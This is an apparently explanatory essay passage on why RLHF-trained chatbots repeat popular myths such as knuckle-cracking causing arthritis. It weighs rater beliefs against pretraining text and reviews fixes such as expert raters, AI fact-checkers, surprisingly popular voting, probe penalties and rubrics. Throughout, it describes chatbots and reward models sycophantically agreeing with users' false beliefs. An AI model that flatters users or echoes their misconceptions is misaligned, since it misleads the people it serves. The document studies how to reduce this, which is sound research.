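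We can't use the table to divide the blame between the raters and the text either, because the split depends on which one changes first. The worst and best cells are about 65 points apart. Changing the raters first and the base model second attributes 52 of those points to the raters and 12 to the text. The opposite order attributes 4 to the raters and 61 to the text. Averaging the two orders gives 28 points to the raters and 37 to the text, but no change a developer could make would produce those effects.

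On the log-odds scale, the effects of changing the raters and changing the base model add up in either order, but each one's share of the total depends on β. Changing the raters divides the odds of a warning by about 13 whichever base model they work on, and changing the base model divides them by about 42 whichever raters are hired. In logarithms these are 2.55 and 3.75, which puts the text's share at 60 percent. The raters' contribution is β times the change in the gap, so at β = 10 it would be 8.5 and the text's share would fall to 31 percent, even with the same text and labels.

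The sum also treats the two contributions as varying separately, but a popular belief can raise both. If a health campaign persuaded half the believers that knuckle-cracking is harmless, it would change the raters' labels and, more slowly, what people write on the web. The chatbot would move diagonally across the table because both factors had changed, and it would be impossible to tell from that move how much each contributed to the improvement. Cleaner text could also change the reward gap directly, because reward models inherit biases from the pretrained models they are built on.

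### Labels are data too

A more basic objection to separating the data from the objective is that RLHF maximises a reward learned from human choices, which are also data. If the reward favours the myth because the raters did, then blaming the objective means blaming data collected later.

Shapira and colleagues make a similar distinction. When a program checks answers, a reward that favours wrong ones means somebody specified the check badly. But they treat a consistent bias in a preference-based reward as statistically reflecting the people who gave the feedback.

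It is still useful to distinguish errors caused by the data from errors caused by the training objective. Kalai and colleagues proved that training a model to predict text produces some errors even when the text contains none, and it would be odd to blame those on the data. Popular myths are harder to attribute to one cause because the false claim appears in the text and may also appear in the raters' labels.

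The best reply to the objection is that a developer can change each part separately, by hiring new raters without retraining the base model or by filtering the training text without changing any labels. These changes cost different amounts and fall to different teams. For the model in the table that gives the warning 30 percent of the time, better raters reduce that to 13 percent and a better base model reduces it to 4 percent. For a model that gives the warning only 1 percent of the time, neither change may be worth much. Even if there is no answer to which part is to blame, a developer can find out which change would reduce the myth most and what it would cost, so it makes sense to keep the two names for choosing a fix.

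Every fix then also tests a possible cause. If a change that affects only one step in the process makes the myth less common, that step was partly responsible for it.

### Better-informed raters

The most obvious fix is to hire experts, which changes the first link, the raters' own beliefs. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much the choice of rater pool matters, using the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. On the 2,885 comparisons where each pool agreed internally, the two pools chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on about half of the comparisons.

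So the choice of rater pool changes a fair number of individual labels. It is less clear whether the changes make the labels more accurate, because the comparisons covered general quality and had no independent answer key. Both pools ranked the six chatbots in the same order, so a company looking only at overall scores would see no benefit from paying for experts, even if the experts had corrected several myths.

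The survey by Macdonald and colleagues gives a better idea of how using expert raters could change the reward for a particular myth. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that believers choose the myth 90 percent of the time and everyone else 20 percent. Among the general public, 64 percent thought that being left-brained or right-brained helps explain differences in learning, which would give a gap of +0.61. Among people who had taken many neuroscience courses, 32 percent thought so, which would give a gap of −0.31, and training would then discourage the myth instead of rewarding it. However, 78 percent of the neuroscience group believed the learning styles myth, so its gap would only fall from +1.74 to +1.08, and training would still reward it.

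A company could instead keep its raters and help them, so that a mistaken belief is less likely to determine their choice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini. Raters hired through Prolific, who could search the web, judged 75.1 percent of the sentences correctly. The majority view of several raters was correct for 80.6 percent, so some of the mistakes must have been particular to individual raters. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7 percent correctly.

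The team accepted the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and sent the other 280 sentences to people. The people's majority verdict was right on 71.3 percent of those sentences, compared with 60.5 percent for the fact-checker. The combination was right on 89.3 percent of all the sentences.

They also tried showing raters different parts of the fact-checker's work. Showing only quotations from web pages and search results, without a verdict, worked best. This raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did not lower it on sentences the fact-checker had misjudged. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but misled raters when it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3 percent with raters who saw only the evidence.

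Showing people evidence they didn't ask for is especially appealing for myths, because someone who is sure that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis won't look it up but may read a quotation from a medical study already on the screen. The experiment didn't test this, since it sampled ordinary answers and didn't record anyone's prior beliefs.

In a later round, more practised raters judged 82.7 percent of all the sentences correctly without help. The evidence no longer measurably helped them, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. Checking is also slow. Unassisted raters judged about 25 sentences an hour, so two five-sentence answers would take them 24 minutes.

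Critiques from other models have had mixed results. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in answers. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. In the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues found that hearing two AI systems debate made judges more accurate than hearing one adviser. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6 percent of sessions with debate, compared with 22.9 percent with one adviser. Sceptics changed their minds in much the same pattern with both. Debate seems to have helped people who were already right stay right more than it helped people with mistaken views correct them.

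Having different people write the prompts and rate the answers would cost little, but this fix has the least evidence. It follows from the author-coupling conjecture, which none of the studies described here has tested directly. It also means the rater is no longer the person who knows best what the request was for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative pools of raters and rebalancing the finished labels so that agreeing answers aren't preferred mainly when users needed correcting. A representative pool would believe popular myths about as often as the public does, so it should help with flattery more than with misconceptions. Rebalancing requires a person or model to decide which of the users' claims are false.

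### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority vote makes a shared error worse, but a different way of combining the same people's answers can sometimes correct it. This changes the link between the labels and the reward. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes (the capital is Harrisburg). The researchers also asked everyone to predict how others would answer, and chose the answer that got more votes than predicted. This "surprisingly popular" answer was no.

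The method works because people who know that a belief is mistaken often know that it is common. Suppose that 60 percent of raters say knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and expect 85 percent of the others to agree. The remaining 40 percent say it doesn't, and expect 70 percent of the others to get it wrong. On average, the raters predict that 79 percent will say it does and 21 percent will say it doesn't. Because 40 percent actually say it doesn't, that answer is "surprisingly popular," and the method selects it over the majority answer.

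Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule picks the best answer given the evidence available to an ideal group. With real people, it made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. The reduction was 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge, the one study that used workers from Mechanical Turk. Those workers mostly predicted votes close to an even split, which gave the method little information to use. This is discouraging for preference labelling, where much of the early data also came from Mechanical Turk.

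The method also needs an informed minority large enough to notice. In one survey, 93 percent of the public believed the learning styles myth. If they expected 90 percent agreement and the other 7 percent expected 80, the average prediction would be about 89 percent. Actual agreement would be higher than predicted, so the myth would count as surprisingly popular.

Raters would have to answer an extra question on every comparison, and several would have to judge the same pair. They would also have to judge which answer is more accurate rather than which is better, because "better" may have no correct answer to recover. Ranking several chatbot answers is harder, since four answers can be put in 24 orders and few people could sensibly predict the popularity of each. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) asks raters for only part of this information and reports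 better rankings than conventional voting rules gave. None of these studies trained a reward model on the results.

### Penalties, rubrics and checkable rewards

Developers can also keep the same labels and change the reward built from them. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

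Papadatos and Freedman tested the penalty on feedback about 300 poems, where the user had said they liked or disliked each poem. As the number of answers to choose from rose, up to 32, the answer that scored best on the original reward followed the user's opinion more closely, while the one that scored best with the penalty followed it less. The method needs access to the reward model's internals, which outsiders usually don't have, and Papadatos and Freedman warn that such probes can be brittle. Feedback on a poem also has no factually correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty would make a chatbot correct a myth.

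Shapira and colleagues work out how large such a penalty needs to be if the only aim is to stop training from making the behaviour more common. In the notation used earlier, it is

penalty = (1/β) × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)

or zero if that number is negative. They prove that of all the chatbots that agree with the user's false belief no more often than the base model did, this penalty gives the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The rest of what the model learned from its raters is disturbed as little as possible.

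With only one warning and one correction, the penalty equals the reward gap. Subtracting 0.49 from the warning's reward would leave the 30 percent model at 30 percent instead of 65. This cancels the raters' contribution but not the text's. When a few warnings are superbly written, the penalty has to be large enough to offset them. In the earlier example, the average reward favoured corrections by 0.85, but at β = 3 the chatbot would still need a penalty of about 1.0 on every warning.

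When the misconception is the rater's own, it is hard to know when to apply the penalty on agreement. Shapira and colleagues designed it for prompts in which the user signals a false belief. A neutral question about knuckles contains no such signal, so it would never trigger the penalty. A developer could penalise the myth itself, but would first need a reliable way to recognise it, and could use the same method to relabel the data.

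Rubrics can limit what a reward learns from biased labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude into 329 separately scored items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them. A language model scored each answer on every item, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores, with weights fitted to the model's own rankings of the answers.

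Because the weights were visible, the team could see that one of their three models, Gemma, had given sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution it was applying discourages sycophancy. When they penalised the sycophancy item, all three models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user liked it. The effect carried over to a type of text they had left out of training.

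Their second experiment is closer to the problem of mistaken raters. They took preference labels about which of two jobs to recommend and flipped a growing share of them to match gender stereotypes. Chatbots trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, and it spread to film recommendations. Recommendations from chatbots trained with the rubric hardly changed. The rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender should benefit, so the reward could not directly express the stereotype.

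A rubric presumably has no item for arthritis either. The labels could still reduce the weight on accuracy, but they could hardly make the reward favor this particular false claim. This protection depends on the model that scores accuracy. If that model scores the myth as accurate, giving accuracy more weight will make things worse. Gaebler and colleagues also trained on the best answers from a fixed set, so they don't know how well the rubric would hold up under full reinforcement learning.

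Rubrics can also introduce errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 appealing values, including supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. After 1,000 steps of training a small Llama model, rubrics that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down. Emphasising values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

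The cleanest fix is to write questions about known myths and reward the chatbot for matching vetted answers instead of relying on raters' opinions. Raters' beliefs would then no longer affect the reward for those questions. Wen and colleagues' models became more accurate when they were rewarded for correct answers, although their tasks did not involve myths. But whoever writes the vetted answers will include only the myths they recognize, so they would miss a false belief that almost everyone shares, including experts.

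### Changing the text

All of these fixes leave the base model's starting rate alone. Removing myths from the training text, or adding corrections, would lower it.

Suppose for simplicity that a model repeats claims in proportion to how often it has read them, and that 30 of every 100 passages about knuckles give the warning while the rest correct it. To bring the rate down to 1 percent, a developer would have to delete almost 98 percent of the warnings or include about 42 times as many corrections. Larger models don't copy their data this directly, and some have learned to prefer the correction without any such effort, but the calculation shows why removing only some of the warnings may achieve little.

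A model's ability to tell truth from error without help seems to depend on the kind of error. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines why prediction training should favour correct answers when the text contradicts itself. In its experiments with very small models, the false answers were either random or followed a consistent false rule. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer 59 percent of the time, while smaller ones did no better than chance. None of the models preferred the truth when the errors followed the main set of consistent false rules.

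A popular myth looks more like the consistent kind of error, because thousands of people make the same mistake in the same words. This is a weak reason not to rely on a model to filter out myths by itself, since the models were tiny and the rules artificial. Another kind of false rule did lose out to the truth, and the paper leaves open why.

A crude filter that deletes myths from the training data would also delete articles that debunk them, because those articles state the myth. A chatbot whose training data never mentioned the claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis would also be poorly equipped to reassure someone worried about it. Retraining a base model is expensive, whereas a company can collect new labels in weeks. Perhaps the main difficulty is that someone has to decide which passages are false. If crowdworkers do this, or a classifier trained on their decisions, their misconceptions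 can affect pretraining as well as feedback training.

### AI raters can bring the myth back

Replacing human raters with language models seems to remove the source of the problem. Shapira and colleagues take their results as support for supervision by rules or models, which wouldn't inherit annotators' biases from the labels. Models are also more accurate than the public about many myths. In Koopman and Zuccon's test of psychology myths, models accepted far fewer than students had.

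The results differ by subject, however. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), people gave wrong answers to 36.2 percent of 28 items about autism, compared with an average of 44.8 percent for the language models. The models did better than people on the more technical or widely debunked claims, such as that screen use causes autism. GPT-4, the most accurate of them, is now an old model, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The pattern is still plausible, because a model can learn a correction that enough people have published but otherwise learns what most people say.

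If so, an AI rater will tend to be wrong about the same myths as the chatbot it judges, because both learned from the same text. A myth would then pass from the text to the labels without any human rater believing it.

Using several models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges built on GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each picked the right answer in 91 to 93 percent of pairs on a standard benchmark. But they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The researchers estimate the number of independent judges that a panel is worth as

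*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.56, the three judges were worth about 1.4. The researchers also made ten judges from five smaller open models by giving each model two different prompts. With a correlation of 0.21, those ten were worth 3.5.

When models fail together, they often give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

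Shared training text is probably not the only cause of correlated answers. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models strings of random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models gave correlated answers. On questions that did have answers, the team polled five models 25 times each and tried five ways of combining the votes. None was reliably more accurate than asking once.

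One of the five was the surprisingly popular rule. On a small set of very hard questions, the opposite of its answer was right 80 percent of the time. Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, also found the rule slightly less accurate than a plain majority when four language models judged 871 items of computer code, and attributes this to their shared pretraining. The rule needs a minority that knows the truth and expects to be outvoted, and models trained on much the same text may not include one.

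AI raters also make the labels on each myth more uniformly right or wrong. In a human pool where 60 percent believe the knuckle myth, the other 40 percent still supply many correct labels, and the gap stays at +0.49. When a single model does all the labeling, nearly all its labels on the myth will be wrong if it has learned the myth as fact, and nearly all will be right otherwise. In the first case, the gap could be several times larger. Switching to AI raters might well improve the average over many myths while making the remaining errors harder to remove, because no dissenting labels would reveal them.

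AI raters' preferences may also reflect those of human raters. Jha found that three open models agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. This may be because developers had trained the models on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha didn't know what data they had used and so could not test this explanation.

Letting the AI rater look things up is the most promising way to break this link. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checker that searched for evidence before giving a verdict, and it was considerably more accurate than the people. Search results contain popular myths too, but they also lead to the medical studies.

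### The missing experiment

The gender experiment by Gaebler and colleagues comes close to testing the later links in the chain. The researchers put a known bias into the labels, and it appeared in the trained chatbot's behaviour. But they created the bias by flipping labels, and a test of the hypothesis about raters would need a bias that comes from what real people believe.

The experiment would begin with the extended version of Sharma and colleagues' test described earlier, in which raters take a quiz on the myths and later compare equally well-written answers to neutral questions. Rahman and colleagues chose judges by their views on COVID-19, which shows that researchers can recruit raters by belief. The quiz might cover 60 myths, ideally ones that about half the raters believe.

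The researchers would then sort the labels into two sets. For each myth, one set would contain the choices of raters who believed it, and the other the choices of raters who didn't. Most people believe some myths and not others, so most raters would contribute to both sets. Comparing generally credulous raters with generally well-informed ones instead would also pick up differences in education, care and taste.

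With 50 labels for each myth in each set, the experiment would need 6,000 choices. That is too few to train a reward model, so the researchers would add each set to the same large body of ordinary preference labels. They could vary the proportion of added labels to find how many it takes before a reward model learns a myth instead of relying on what it has learned about accuracy elsewhere. They would then train two chatbots from the same base model, with the same optimisation pressure, and ask both neutral questions in new wording.

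If raters' beliefs matter, the chatbot trained on believers' labels should repeat the myths more often than the base model did, and the other chatbot should repeat them less often. If both repeat them more often, the cause is more likely to be the answers' style or a leaning that the reward model inherited. If both repeat them less often, even believers' labels don't outweigh the effect of the rest of the training. The quiz would also show whether the effect is largest for the most confident raters, as the COVID-19 debates suggest.

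Repeating this with a second base model, trained on text with added corrections, would provide a measurement for every cell of the two-by-two table. It would also test whether the contributions of the text and the raters are additive on the log-odds scale.

Researchers can't easily do this with existing data. Jha looked for other datasets to compare groups of raters, but PRISM has only one person rating each conversation, and HelpSteer2 was published without recording who gave which score. Even when a dataset identifies its raters, they would be taking a quiz after reading the answers, and corrections in those answers may have changed their minds.
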